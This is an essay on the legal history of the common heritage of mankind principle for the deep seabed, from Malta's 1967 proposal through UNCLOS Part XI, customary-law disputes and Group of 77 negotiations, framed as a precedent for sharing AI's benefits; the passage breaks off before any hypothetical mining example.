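# The common heritage of mankind in the deep seabed and outer space as a precedent for sharing the benefits of AI

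## Malta's 1967 proposal and the seabed beyond national jurisdiction

The common heritage of mankind is a principle of international law for resources that lie outside every state's territory. Under it, no state or company may own these resources. States manage them jointly, and all countries share the benefits, with special regard for developing ones. Governments wrote the principle into a 1979 agreement on the Moon and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and writers have since proposed similar terms for other things, including artificial intelligence. The diplomatic work began with the deep seabed. On 1 November 1967, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, spoke for over three hours to a committee of the UN General Assembly and asked it to keep the seabed from becoming anyone's property.

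### Where national jurisdiction ended

In the 1960s a coastal state governed a narrow belt of water, the territorial sea, much as it governed its land. The high seas beyond it were open to the ships of every country. Governments had never agreed how wide the territorial sea should be. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to settle the question, as a speaker at the third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea later recalled.

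In 1945 President Truman claimed United States control over the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow submerged edge of the continent, where it adjoined the American coast. Hardly any government objected, and several made much larger claims of their own. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave every coastal state sovereign rights over the adjacent seabed down to a depth of 200 metres or, past that, "to where the depth of the superjacent waters admits of the exploitation" of its resources.

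That last clause set no outer limit on the continental shelf. Pardo reviewed the competing readings of it in his speech, recorded verbatim in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). Some lawyers relied on the word "adjacent" and held that the shelf must stop somewhere near the coast. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda replied that, by the Convention's definition, all the submerged land in the world was continental shelf. On Oda's reading, a state could extend its shelf as its technology improved until it met that of the state on the opposite shore, and whoever governed Clipperton or the Azores would acquire an enormous stretch of ocean floor. Practice was moving in the same direction. The United States had leased tracts several hundred fathoms down, on a legal opinion that its leasing power extended as far as exploitation was technically feasible. The region "beyond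 national jurisdiction" therefore shrank with every advance in drilling.

### Nodules, and two Roman categories

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction is mostly mud, with polymetallic nodules lying loose on it in places, typically under 1,500 to 6,000 metres of water. The nodules are about the size and shape of potatoes and are rich in manganese and iron, with smaller amounts of nickel, copper and cobalt. The British *Challenger* expedition found them in the 1870s, and they remained a curiosity for ninety years. In 1965 the American engineer John Mero published a book arguing that companies could mine them at a profit, and that the Pacific alone held enough of some metals to last for thousands of years.

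Lawyers already had two categories that might apply to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A *res nullius* belongs to nobody until someone effectively occupies it and becomes its owner. A *res communis* is open to everyone's use and cannot be owned. In *Arvid Pardo*, Buttigieg (2016) traces the sea's status as *res communis* to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. After a Dutch admiral seized a Portuguese galleon in the Straits of Malacca in 1603, the Dutch East India Company hired Grotius to justify the capture. Spain and Portugal claimed a right to exclude everyone else from the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Grotius argued that this exclusion was illegal because nobody had ever appropriated the sea and it had to stay open for common use.

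Neither *res nullius* nor *res communis* suits a field of nodules. If the seabed is *res nullius*, the first state able to occupy it owns it. If it is *res communis*, nobody can own the seabed, but a company with the right equipment may still take the nodules and owes the rest of the world nothing. The company also has a problem, because no one can grant it a site and keep rivals away. In 1965 a committee reporting to a White House conference argued that producers needed exclusive rights over large areas and that a UN agency should grant them. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) reproduces the committee's report in a detailed history of the negotiations. It is an insiders' history, since Satya Nandan led Fiji's delegation and at one time chaired the developing countries' group.

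### What Pardo feared

Pardo argued that new technology and existing law would together allow states to appropriate the deep seabed. Engineers were building a submersible to collect nodules at depths down to 4,000 metres, and other vessels, due within two years, would work below 7,000. The 1958 definition of the continental shelf gave any state with such machines a legal excuse to claim more of the seabed. He predicted a "competitive scramble" for the ocean floor, with greater consequences than the nineteenth-century division of Africa and Asia, and he thought it would be irreversible once states had acted.

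He also warned poor countries with long coastlines that any hope of doing well from a division of the seabed was an "utter illusion". A technologically advanced state, he said, would not leave a rich deposit alone merely because it fell under the theoretical jurisdiction of a neighbour that could not reach it.

The military part of the speech gets less attention now, but Pardo expected governments to care more about security than about minerals. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles kept the balance of terror stable because nobody could find them, so each side knew the other could still strike back after an attack. Tracking devices on the ocean floor could end that immunity, and such devices already existed. Pardo also foresaw anti-missile systems on undersea mountain ranges and mobile launchers moving slowly near the bottom. He expected that a state with a fixed installation would need to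 protect it from spying, and so would claim control of the surrounding seabed and then of the water above, ending the traditional freedom of the high seas.

Pardo relied on optimistic views of how soon seabed mining would begin. Secretary-General U Thant reported in February 1968 that most people in the industry thought the nodules' commercial value was highly uncertain and likely to remain so for years, perhaps for a decade or two. Pardo's legal argument was stronger because it did not depend on nodule mining, and governments were already leasing seabed beyond the 200-metre line.

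### The agency, and why Malta asked for it

In August 1967, Malta set out its plan in a memorandum attached to the UN General Assembly's *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967). Malta proposed a treaty that would bar national appropriation of the seabed, reserve it permanently for peaceful purposes and direct the net financial benefits primarily to the development of poor countries. An international agency would regulate and supervise all activity there.

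In the afternoon half of his speech, quoted by Nandan and colleagues, Pardo said the agency he had in mind would hold jurisdiction "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries". A trustee controls a thing for someone else's benefit, so the agency could license and police mining without owning the seabed. Pardo did not want the United Nations itself to do the job, although he represented one of its smallest members. He said that states that could already work at these depths were unlikely to submit to a body in which small countries had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union.

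The record collected by Nandan and colleagues shows that a private American group, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, proposed a UN Marine Resources Agency in 1966, a year before Pardo's proposal. This makes it hard to accept, as it stands, Buttigieg's claim that Pardo added international governance to an older idea of stewardship. The president of the 1958 conference, Prince Waithayakon of Thailand, had also already called the sea the common heritage of mankind. But the American group wanted its agency to hold ownership rights, while Pardo's trustee would not hold them. Malta, as a government, could also put the matter on the General Assembly's agenda and keep it there.

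A member of the US Congress had publicly asked who prompted Malta to make the proposal, and wondered whether it was acting as a sounding board for the British. Pardo denied that any other country had even advised Malta. He said that Malta, as an island state, naturally took an interest in the sea.

Malta also had reasons beyond geography for making the proposal. It had become independent in 1964, and according to Buttigieg its prime minister, George Borg Olivier, had asked the philosopher and priest Peter Serracino Inglott what a small nation could do for peace. Serracino Inglott had no good answer until Pardo's drafts began arriving from New York. He connected them with Pope John XXIII's teaching on the common good and concluded that Malta should propose a common heritage in certain resources, including the seabed and, "even more clearly", knowledge. This account is a recollection published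 in 2013 and may have been shaped by hindsight. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a friendly witness, adds a plainer motive in her introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975): weak states gain most from a strong international order, and the proposal gave a very small state a significant part to play. Pardo himself had spent thirteen years in the UN division for colonial territories, which may be why he so readily thought of the scramble for Africa.

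### From a committee to a declaration

Malta softened its proposal before the debate opened. It replaced the words "declaration and treaty" in the title of its agenda item with "examination of the question", explaining that the original title put too much weight on legal objectives. Malta had asked for a common heritage, but the resolution adopted in December 1967 recognised a "common interest of mankind" in the seabed and set up a temporary committee of thirty-five states to study the subject. Pardo still called it an indispensable first step. At the UN General Assembly's *1639th Plenary Meeting* (1967), the delegates of Paraguay and Nepal complained that the committee had no seat for a landlocked developing country.

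The main votes of the next three years, as the plenary record and Nandan and colleagues give them, were these:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 1967 | Resolution 2340: temporary seabed committee | 99 | 0 | none recorded |
| 21 December 1968 | Resolution 2467 A: standing Sea-Bed Committee | 112 | 0 | 7 |
| 15 December 1969 | Resolution 2574 C: detailed study of an international authority | 100 | 0 | 11 |
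| 15 December 1969 | Resolution 2574 D: moratorium | 62 | 28 | 28 |
| 17 December 1970 | Resolution 2749: Declaration of Principles | 108 | 0 | 14 |

Delegates agreed readily on studying the seabed but less readily on who would run it. In 1968 a request for a first study of "international machinery", meaning an organisation with powers over mining, passed in committee by 77 votes to 9 with 18 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted against, and its delegate warned that such a body would serve "international imperialist monopolies". Britain, the United States and other Western states abstained because they had not yet decided what kind of regime they wanted. In the Sea-Bed Committee's legal debates the following year, many delegations found *res nullius* and *res communis* of little practical use for the ocean floor, and some thought common heritage had no legal content.

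The moratorium resolution of 1969 led to the first real confrontation. Its sponsors, all developing countries at the outset, wanted to stop anyone from pre-empting the talks by mining or claiming the seabed. Until an international regime existed, states and companies were to refrain from exploiting the area's resources, and no claim to any part of it would be recognised. Most industrialised states opposed the text, and the American delegate pointed out that, like almost any General Assembly resolution, it was not binding. It could therefore restrain mining only if the governments that had opposed it chose to comply. Its value was in stating what the majority believed the law should be.

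A year later the Assembly adopted the Declaration of Principles with no votes against. The Sea-Bed Committee had failed to agree on principles, so its chairman, Shirley Amerasinghe of Ceylon, consulted the members privately and drafted a text. He described it as "the highest degree of agreement attainable" and admitted that it fell short of consensus. Under the Declaration, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, called "the Area", and its resources were the common heritage of mankind. No state or person could appropriate the Area, and a future treaty would govern all mining there.

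In May 1970 even President Nixon used the phrase, proposing that every nation give up its claims to seabed resources beyond a depth of 200 metres, treat them as the common heritage of mankind and collect royalties to help developing countries.

### What the Declaration left undefined

Amerasinghe's text won 108 votes partly because it postponed the hardest questions. It placed the Area beyond the limits of national jurisdiction without fixing those limits, so states declared a common heritage without knowing its size. Any seabed that coastal states later added to their own zones would reduce the Area. On the same day, the Assembly called a new conference on the law of the sea for 1973 and asked it to define the Area precisely.

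The text promised "equitable sharing" but gave no formula for it. States were to give particular consideration to the needs of developing countries, whether through cash, cheaper metals, training or a share in the mining was left unsettled. It also did not describe the "appropriate international machinery" that would do the sharing. Some industrialised states wanted a modest office that would license their companies. The Group of 77, a negotiating coalition of developing states, wanted an authority that would do the mining itself. The group's members saw seabed minerals as a chance to narrow the gap between rich and poor nations.

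Disarmament talks took up Pardo's military fears separately. The Declaration reserved the Area for peaceful purposes but left the details to those talks, which led to a 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed. The treaty did not cover the tracking devices that had worried Pardo, and Borgese was still calling for international control of them in 1975.

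States also disagreed about whether they could mine the deep seabed before the new regime was in place. The United States had accepted the words "common heritage" in 1970, but in 1974 it maintained that such mining was already lawful as a reasonable use of the high seas and that the Declaration had not changed this. The Group of 77 held that the Declaration had removed the seabed from the freedom of the high seas, and that any country that authorised mining on its own would be breaking international law.

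## What the common heritage principle requires and whom it binds

The dispute over national mining was about what a common heritage obliged anyone to do, which the 1970 Declaration had only outlined. Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) supplied the detail. Article 136 declares in one sentence that the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. The articles after it impose duties but do not define the phrase.

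Lawyers therefore infer the elements from the surrounding text, and their lists differ. A post on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, lists six. *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, finds that states agree on only three: nobody may claim sovereignty over the territory, its exploitation must benefit humanity in at least some small way, and its use must be peaceful.

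### The elements, article by article

The ban on appropriation is the clearest requirement. Under Article 137(1), no state may claim sovereignty or sovereign rights over any part of the Area or its resources, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of them. Other states must refuse to recognise such a claim. A court could apply these rules as written, since it would need to establish little more than what a government had claimed and whether it lay within the Area. The United States never joined the Convention but accepts a similar rule. In its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, it disclaims sovereignty over the deep seabed and ownership of any areas or resources there.

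International management is harder to separate from an institution. Article 137(2) vests all rights to the resources in "mankind as a whole" and requires the Seabed Authority to act on its behalf. Mankind cannot itself grant or refuse a mining contract, so this provision had no practical content until the Authority existed. A tribunal can now check whether a miner has the Authority's approval. Article 139 makes states responsible for ensuring that their nationals comply with Part XI, and liable for damage if they fail to do so.

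The Convention set up the Seabed Disputes Chamber to consider such questions. *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* (Egede and Charles, 2021) quotes a 2011 advisory opinion in which the Chamber used the common heritage principle to help interpret other duties in Part XI and explain why states that sponsor miners must supervise them. The Chamber's first contentious cases came only in 2026, when two mining contractors sued the Authority. The Chamber ruled on their requests for provisional measures that July, as Antsygina reports in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*.

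Benefit sharing depends almost entirely on the Authority. Article 140 requires states and companies to carry out activities in the Area for the benefit of mankind as a whole, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who have not attained independence. It also requires the Authority to share the financial and other economic benefits equitably, through an appropriate mechanism and without discrimination, but the Convention contains no formula for doing so. A court could probably strike down a scheme that left out landlocked countries, because under Article 140 geography must not matter, but it could not determine from the text how much Bolivia or Chad should receive.

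Article 141 opens the Area to all states "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Egede and Charles point out that states and writers disagree about whether this prohibits all military use or only what the UN Charter already forbids. Article 138 gives some support to the second reading because it requires states to follow the Charter's principles in the Area. On that reading, the submarine-tracking devices that worried Pardo would be lawful.

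Protection for future generations has the weakest basis in the text, because Part XI never mentions them. *Activities in the Area for the benefit of "mankind as a whole"* (Friedman, 2025) reports that some delegations raised the idea during the negotiations, but the conference left it out of the final text. Writers infer this protection from the word "heritage" and from two articles. Article 145 requires measures to protect the marine environment from mining and directs the Authority to adopt rules against pollution and damage to flora and fauna. Article 149 covers archaeological and historical objects, such as shipwrecks, which finders must preserve or dispose of for the benefit of mankind as a whole, with particular regard to the preferential rights of the country of origin. A court could ask whether the Authority had adopted environmental rules at all, but neither article specifies how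 many nodules the present generation should leave on the seabed.

### A company that takes the nodules and claims nothing

Jain (2025), in *Common Heritage of Mankind*, classes the deep seabed as a kind of *res communis*. This explains the ban on owning the ocean floor, but it leaves out Part XI's rules on nodules after they are recovered. If the seabed were merely *res communis*, a company that claimed no site and didn't try to keep rivals away could lift a shipload of nodules from the Area and keep them, as a trawler keeps its catch.

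The Convention treats minerals differently before and after they are recovered. On the seabed they are "resources", which nobody may transfer to anyone else. Once recovered they become "minerals", which a miner may sell, but only in accordance with Part XI and the Authority's rules. Article 137(3) adds that nobody can acquire rights in recovered minerals in any other way, and that no such claim may be recognised. A company from a state that has joined the Convention therefore cannot lawfully sell minerals it recovered outside these rules, even if it never claimed any of the seabed.

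If the company comes from a state outside the Convention, the outcome depends on which parts of Article 137 bind non-parties. If the ban on claiming territory binds them but the rule on selling minerals does not, the company may keep its nodules. The US Act of 1980 takes this position, disclaiming ownership of the seabed while licensing companies to mine it.

The company may still have trouble finding a buyer, because a smelter is likely to be in a state that has joined the Convention, and those states must not recognise the company's title to the nodules. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *May the United States Unilaterally Conduct or Regulate Activities in the Area*, argues that purchasers who know where the minerals came from could also be liable. He relies on one judge's opinion in a case about Namibia, which is weak support for a rule about nodules.

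### Province, trust and public good

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind". That phrase describes an activity, whereas Article 136 describes a place and its resources. There is an old dispute over whether this difference in wording has legal consequences. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* finds the space treaty's rules on free access, non-appropriation and peaceful use strikingly similar to what remains of common heritage in the seabed regime since the 1994 Agreement. But the space treaty created no body like the Seabed Authority.

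A public trust is a doctrine of American property law under which a state government holds certain natural resources for the use of its citizens. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that Illinois had broken such a trust by handing part of Chicago's waterfront to a railway company. The doctrine clearly resembles Pardo's "trustee for all countries", and the article proposes modelling common heritage on it. Countries would specify what the trust covers, who benefits, who acts as trustee, and how the beneficiary can enforce the trust if the trustee fails. Part XI is weakest on enforcement. The American doctrine, in its strongest form, allows citizens to challenge their government in court, but a fisherman in Fiji who thinks the Authority is neglecting mankind's interests has no comparable right under the Convention.

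"Global public good" is an economics term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using, such as a stable climate or the eradication of smallpox. Nodules don't fit this definition, because once one company takes a nodule, no other company can have it. Common heritage is a legal status that states give a resource, whether or not it is a public good. Scientific knowledge of the seabed comes much closer to the economists' definition, and Article 143 calls for states to share it.

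### Whether the principle binds states that never joined

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, but customary international law can bind the others. It forms when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

Much state practice supports the principle. The International Seabed Authority (2026) counted 171 states and the European Union as members at the end of March 2026. Many of these states have passed laws that allow mining in the Area only with the Authority's involvement. In 1984 the United States and seven allies agreed to coordinate mining outside the Convention, and the Group of 77 called the arrangement "wholly illegal". All seven allies have since joined the Convention, as Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes. When President Trump ordered officials in April 2025 to speed up American permits for the Area,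 the African Group and 39 members of the Authority reaffirmed that the Authority alone had jurisdiction there.

The United States disputes that this practice is evidence of customary law. It told the Authority's Assembly in July 2025 that Part XI was a contract among its parties and that seabed mining remained a freedom of the high seas (*U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8*, 2025). It argued that states that work through the Authority do so because a treaty obliges them to, so their conduct cannot show that they believe in a separate customary duty. It added that if Part XI were custom, every state would have a right to take part in the Authority as a member, a right it said nobody had ever recognised.

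The American argument about treaty compliance is strong, because when Germany applies to the Authority for a mining contract, it may only be keeping its treaty promise. Protests against states outside the Convention are better evidence of customary law. The Convention obliges its parties to withhold recognition from unauthorised mining, but not to assert that the United States is already breaking the law. According to Egede's *2025 Executive Order on Seabed Mining*, the European Union and China have both asserted this. Supporters of customary status concede that custom cannot include an organisation's internal procedures, so a state might owe duties concerning the seabed without being a member of the Authority.

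In *Three Legal Constraints on U.S. Unilateral Deep-Sea Mining*, Antsygina (2026) accepts that non-appropriation, benefit sharing, peaceful use and environmental protection have become customary law, but doubts that the requirement to mine only through the International Seabed Authority has. The International Court of Justice has held that the practice of "specially affected" states carries particular weight in forming customary law, and the United States is plainly one of these states because of its technology and its long part in the negotiations. But a non-member cannot sponsor a contractor or vote on the mining code, so Antsygina argues that its absence from these activities cannot count as agreement to the requirement. She draws a comparison with the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, which reviews claims to the outer shelf. The Commission has received 98 submissions,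 and nobody infers from them that non-parties must submit their claims too.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho takes almost the opposite view. He argues that the ban on mining outside the Convention is the part most certainly customary, because the principle would be "largely useless" without it. That is a good reason to want the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is custom. The protests of the 1980s and of 2025 against exactly this kind of mining are stronger evidence for his view. Antsygina's argument also has a gap, since the Convention is open to every state and the United States has chosen to stay outside the Authority. On balance, the ban on appropriation looks secure as custom, but the Authority's exclusive control does not.

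Older opinion is divided in much the same way. Jain contrasts the German jurist Rüdiger Wolfrum, who wrote in 2009 that common heritage was part of customary law, with the American scholar Christopher Joyner, who thought it too vague and too little supported by practice to be customary law. No international court has settled the question. The cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber are between contractors and the Authority, and the United States is not a party to them.

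### The American objection

Even if the whole of Part XI has become custom, a state can escape a customary rule if it objected while the rule was forming, made its objection clear to other states and has maintained it since. The UN's International Law Commission calls these requirements stringent and puts the burden of proof on the objector. A few scholars, including the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, have denied that this "persistent objector" rule exists. Egede accepts the rule but thinks the United States does not meet its requirements.

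The American case begins in 1982, when the United States called the seabed regime "purely contractual in character" at the end of the law of the sea conference. President Reagan repeated in 1983 that seabed mining was a freedom open to all nations. The United States told the Assembly in 2025 that its position had been "clear and consistent" for over forty years, and cited the 1980 Act and the exploration licences renewed under it.

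Egede, who sits on the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission but writes in a personal capacity, collects the exceptions:

- The United States voted for the 1970 Declaration, and the 1980 Act itself affirms support for common heritage, on the expectation that a treaty would define it.
- It signed the 1994 Agreement, applied it provisionally and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998. It could have declined provisional application, as Morocco did.
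- Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all tried to get the Convention ratified.
- In 2016, during talks on marine biodiversity, its delegation said that it supported applying common heritage "to mineral resources in the Area".

These do not all count equally. A president who asks the Senate to approve a treaty has not admitted that it already binds the country, and if anything the request suggests that it does not. Much the same is true of signing the 1994 Agreement. The 1970 vote and the 1980 Act are consistent with each other, since in both the United States accepted the phrase but left its content to a later treaty. The 2016 statement is harder to explain this way, because by then the content existed, and the delegation endorsed the principle as the Convention sets it out, opposing only its extension to genetic resources.

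The United States has fairly steadily resisted the idea that it needs the Authority's permission to mine. It has objected much less consistently to the common heritage principle itself. Even Antsygina, who doubts that the Authority has an exclusive role under customary international law, denies that the United States can claim to be a persistent objector to the principle's core elements.

Some writers argue that the objection is irrelevant because common heritage is a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, like the ban on genocide, from which no state may exempt itself. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho defends this view, partly because Article 311(6) forbids parties to amend the basic principle of common heritage or to join any agreement that departs from it. In 1979 Chile proposed that the Convention declare the principle peremptory, but the proposal failed. Jain adds that a treaty cannot create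 a peremptory norm alone, because such a norm needs the acceptance of the international community as a whole. The claim that common heritage is peremptory is premature while the status of some of its elements as customary law is still in doubt.

### Who counts as mankind

Under Article 140, the Area should benefit "mankind", which could mean the parties to the Convention, all states, peoples, every living person, or people not yet born. Friedman applies the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation to these possibilities and concludes that the word means states.

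The texts and the negotiations suggest that "mankind" refers mainly to states. Article 140 follows "mankind as a whole" with a mention of states and of peoples who are not yet self-governing, and the 1970 Declaration spoke of sharing "by States". During the negotiations, some delegates said that mankind meant human beings and a few mentioned future generations, but Friedman found that most references were to states. The dictionary meaning of "mankind" favours individuals. So, at first sight, does a comparison with Article 82, which expressly directs payments for mining on the outer continental shelf to "States Parties", suggesting that the drafters would have named the parties in Article 140 if they had meant only them. Friedman compares the result to usufruct, the right in civil law to enjoy property that belongs to someone else. On her account, states hold the primary right, and individuals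 may benefit through them.

Practical difficulties support the same reading. No one can collect a payment for the unborn, and the non-governmental organisations that speak for individuals at the Authority may observe but not vote. But these difficulties do not prove what the word means, because a guardian can receive money for a child, and a treaty could in principle set up a fund for future generations.

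The Authority's documents are inconsistent about who should benefit. Its secretariat and Finance Committee treat its members as the eligible beneficiaries, in their capacity as representatives of humanity. Other Authority papers acknowledge that each individual may have an equal claim, and that the interests of future generations count. Limiting the benefits to members is also hard to reconcile with the argument that common heritage binds everyone, because a state outside the Convention would then have to respect mankind's rights in the Area without having a share in them.

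In March 2023 Solomon Pili Kahoʻohalahala, a Native Hawaiian, opened a meeting of the Authority with a traditional chant. He and other Indigenous leaders, who had come with Greenpeace, delivered a petition from 56 Indigenous groups in 34 countries for a total ban on seabed mining. Ranganathan (2024), in *Ownership in the Deep Seas*, argues that common heritage can and should include Indigenous peoples, but that a wider definition of mankind would not help them much, because they could take part only on terms that already assumed commercial mining. Michael Lodge, then the Authority's Secretary-General, and a co-author wrote in 2018 that common heritage "does not imply any moral or philosophical concept". The United States, which has no vote at the Authority, represents Hawaiian interests there.

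## Shared control: what the Group of 77 won at the Law of the Sea conference

The Seabed Authority existed only in rival drafts when the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in New York in December 1973. That session dealt with procedure. Substantive negotiations began in Caracas the following June and lasted until 1982. *Results of the Third Law of the Sea Conference 1974 to 1976*, a GAO audit report to the US Congress, puts the number of countries at Caracas at about 150. Part XI was the hardest part to agree on, because the 1970 Declaration had not settled whether the Authority should license mining companies or do the mining itself.

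### From a phrase to a demand

In 1971 thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states proposed that the Authority should have a commercial arm and mine the seabed directly or through joint ventures. According to Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, the Latin Americans first treated the seabed as a bargaining chip for 200-mile zones off their own coasts, which they wanted more. The proposal soon became more than a bargaining chip. Delegates from Peru, Chile and Mexico argued that licensing private companies was incompatible with common heritage, and that a government that had accepted the 1970 Declaration should therefore accept an international mining body. This was a bold reading of the Declaration, which provided only for "appropriate international machinery".

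The Group of 77 took up the demand for a mining arm, the Enterprise, and wanted each state to have one vote in the Authority's decisions. Most industrialised states opposed any limits on output and wanted voting rules that gave them an effective veto. Nandan and colleagues found that these basic positions hardly changed during the conference.

In 1974 the seabed also became part of the New International Economic Order, a UN General Assembly programme to give poor countries a larger share of the world's wealth, technology and economic decisions. This made compromise harder for the United States, because it did not want to accept a rule on technology at the seabed talks that it was resisting elsewhere.

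### Numbers, chairs and drafts

The Group of 77 had 114 members by 1979, about three-quarters of the states at the conference. *The Group of 77 at the United Nations* (Friedman and Williams, 1979) notes that the group's members also held the presidency and the chairs of the committees on the seabed and on coastal waters. The Western group held none of the top posts.

A majority of that size could have passed almost any text, but the conference had adopted a "Gentleman's Agreement" not to vote on substantive matters until delegates had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Alan Beesley, Canada's ambassador, defended this rule in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983), arguing that agreements reached by outvoting a minority do not last. This argument was especially strong for the seabed, because a regime the mining countries rejected would have had hardly anyone to regulate.

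Consensus also helped the majority. Instead of voting, delegates negotiated over drafts written by the committee chairmen, and a state that disliked a clause had to persuade others to remove it. Paul Bamela Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, produced its first single text in 1975. He later said he had drawn on the 1970 Declaration and the declaration on the New International Economic Order. But his text did not adopt the Group of 77's whole programme, and it left both camps dissatisfied.

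The group needed a common position before it could use these advantages, and its members reached one by trading favours. *The Third World and the Law of the Sea* (Hope-Thompson, 1980) quotes the head of Jamaica's delegation, who explained that each country needed mass support and so none would risk alienating the others. Friedman and Williams imagine a typical meeting in which Algeria and Tanzania demand an Authority with complete control, Singapore replies that without private companies there will be no mining at all, and many undecided delegates follow the moderates. Friedman had served with the American delegation, but the imagined scene fits the compromise that the group eventually accepted.

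Many of those undecided delegates had little at stake. Edward Miles, who observed the 1975 session and whom Friedman and Williams quote, thought that for most countries the seabed involved "no serious substantive interests". These countries expected overheads and compensation to consume nearly all the revenue, and many had sent delegates without formal instructions. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, made the same complaint to President Ford, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976), and wanted to deal with heads of state instead. The lack of direct interest made it easy to stay united and to hold out for a principle, since a delegate whose country would never mine lost little if the talks failed.

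### The package deal

The Group of 77's other source of strength was the conference's agenda. The major powers had wanted a short list of topics, but developing countries, joined by Canada and Norway, insisted on dealing with every use of the sea at once. According to the United Nations record, the president defined the resulting "package deal" as allowing a delegation to reserve its position on any provision "until it had received satisfaction on other issues" vital to it. Delegates also agreed to write a single treaty that allowed no reservations. Beesley admitted that his own country, Canada, had shown why they needed this when it ratified only the one convention it liked after the 1958 conference.

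The naval powers wanted free passage through straits. Most governments now favoured a twelve-mile territorial sea, which would have put many of the roughly 116 straits used by international shipping inside some state's waters. The United States and the Soviet Union needed to send warships and submarines through those straits and to fly over them. The draft treaty gave both countries a right of "transit passage", which coastal states could not suspend at will. A government that wanted this right by treaty would have to accept the seabed terms too.

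This leverage had limits. The coalition had no common view on the width of the territorial sea, and only the states bordering straits had a concession to make. Friedman and Williams add that delegates settled the straits question early. But the settlement remained a draft until the whole treaty was ready, and anyone could reopen it. Burn (1981) warned in the *Multinational Monitor* that if the Reagan administration reopened the mining clauses, the Group of 77 might well reopen the clauses on navigation rights.

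### Splits inside the group

The members' interests diverged as soon as the talks turned from principle to money. Chile, Peru, Zaire, Zambia, Gabon and Brazil exported metals that nodules contain. They feared that seabed mining would lower prices, so they wanted limits on seabed output and compensation for lost earnings. Importing countries in the same coalition would have gained from cheaper metal. The exporters had rich allies in Canada and Australia, which sold the same minerals. Beesley recalls that Canada and the United States together worked out the first part of the formula that would cap seabed nickel.

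Landlocked states and states with short coasts or narrow continental shelves formed a bloc of more than fifty, which included both rich countries, such as Austria, and poor ones, such as Chad. Together they had more than a third of the votes, enough in theory to block a treaty. They wanted a share of seabed revenue and access to their neighbours' fish. Their coastal partners in the Group of 77 were often unwilling to grant that access. Venezuela, for example, refused to let nearby Caribbean islands take its surplus fish.

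The coastal states did the most damage to the common heritage. Several Latin American governments had claimed 200-mile territorial seas, and the conference eventually gave every coastal state a 200-mile exclusive economic zone, where it controls the resources but not the passage of ships. The Convention also extended the continental shelf past 200 miles wherever the submerged edge of the continent continues, and both extensions shrank the Area. Mann Borgese (1978) pointed out in *Expanding the Common Heritage* that in 1967 or 1970 one could still have read the common heritage to include offshore oil worth billions of dollars. By 1978 the coastal states had claimed most of that oil for themselves, and the Group of 77 was negotiating mainly over nodules.

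The quarrel became public in 1978. The conference's president, Shirley Amerasinghe, lost his accreditation after a political change in Sri Lanka, and the Latin Americans challenged his right to stay. Some of them suspected him of favouring the landlocked states. African, Arab and Asian delegations outvoted them and kept him in office. The coalition still held together on the seabed, the issue on which Beesley says it reached a common position most easily.

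### Kissinger's offers of 1976

The United States had begun to shift its position in 1975. In a speech in Montreal that August, which Oelsner reported for the *New York Times*, Kissinger suggested that states and their companies should mine alongside an international organisation working primarily for developing nations. In April 1976 he said the United States could not accept an Authority with exclusive access to the seabed, but would accept an Enterprise that mined on the same conditions as everyone else. Under his plan, each company would propose two sites. The Authority would keep one for itself or for developing countries, and the company would mine the other. Kissinger also accepted temporary limits on production.

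American diplomats reported in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 1508 From the Mission to the United Nations* that the idea of reserving sites was already familiar to the conference. A senior American's willingness to endorse it was new. The next draft adopted a version of this "parallel system", and many in the Group of 77 disliked it. They said that without ships, money or know-how, the Enterprise would own sites it could not mine.

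Kissinger's officials saw that they would have to make concessions. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record*, one of them, Carlyle Maw, says that the government needed to agree on financing the Enterprise and on "something on quotas", and that it wanted a clear right of access in return. On 1 September Kissinger went to New York and offered enough finance for the Enterprise to start mining at about the same time as the companies, along with treaty provisions on technology that would gradually cancel the industrialised states' advantage. The idea of a later conference to review the whole system also dates from this visit.

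Kissinger's position at home was weak. In a separate U.S. Department of State *Memorandum of Conversation*, a colleague told him that Alan Greenspan, then the president's chief economic adviser, had serious concerns about the Enterprise and would probably support a national mining law. Kissinger wanted to tell the public that the United States could go no further until it heard from the Group of 77. President Ford lost the election two months after Kissinger's September visit.

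### One application under the 1982 terms

The conference spent the next several years turning these offers into treaty articles, much of the time in a working group of twenty-one states. The 1982 Convention let both the Enterprise and companies sponsored by a member state mine the seabed. The 1994 Agreement changed many of the terms. The original design is easiest to follow through a hypothetical example.

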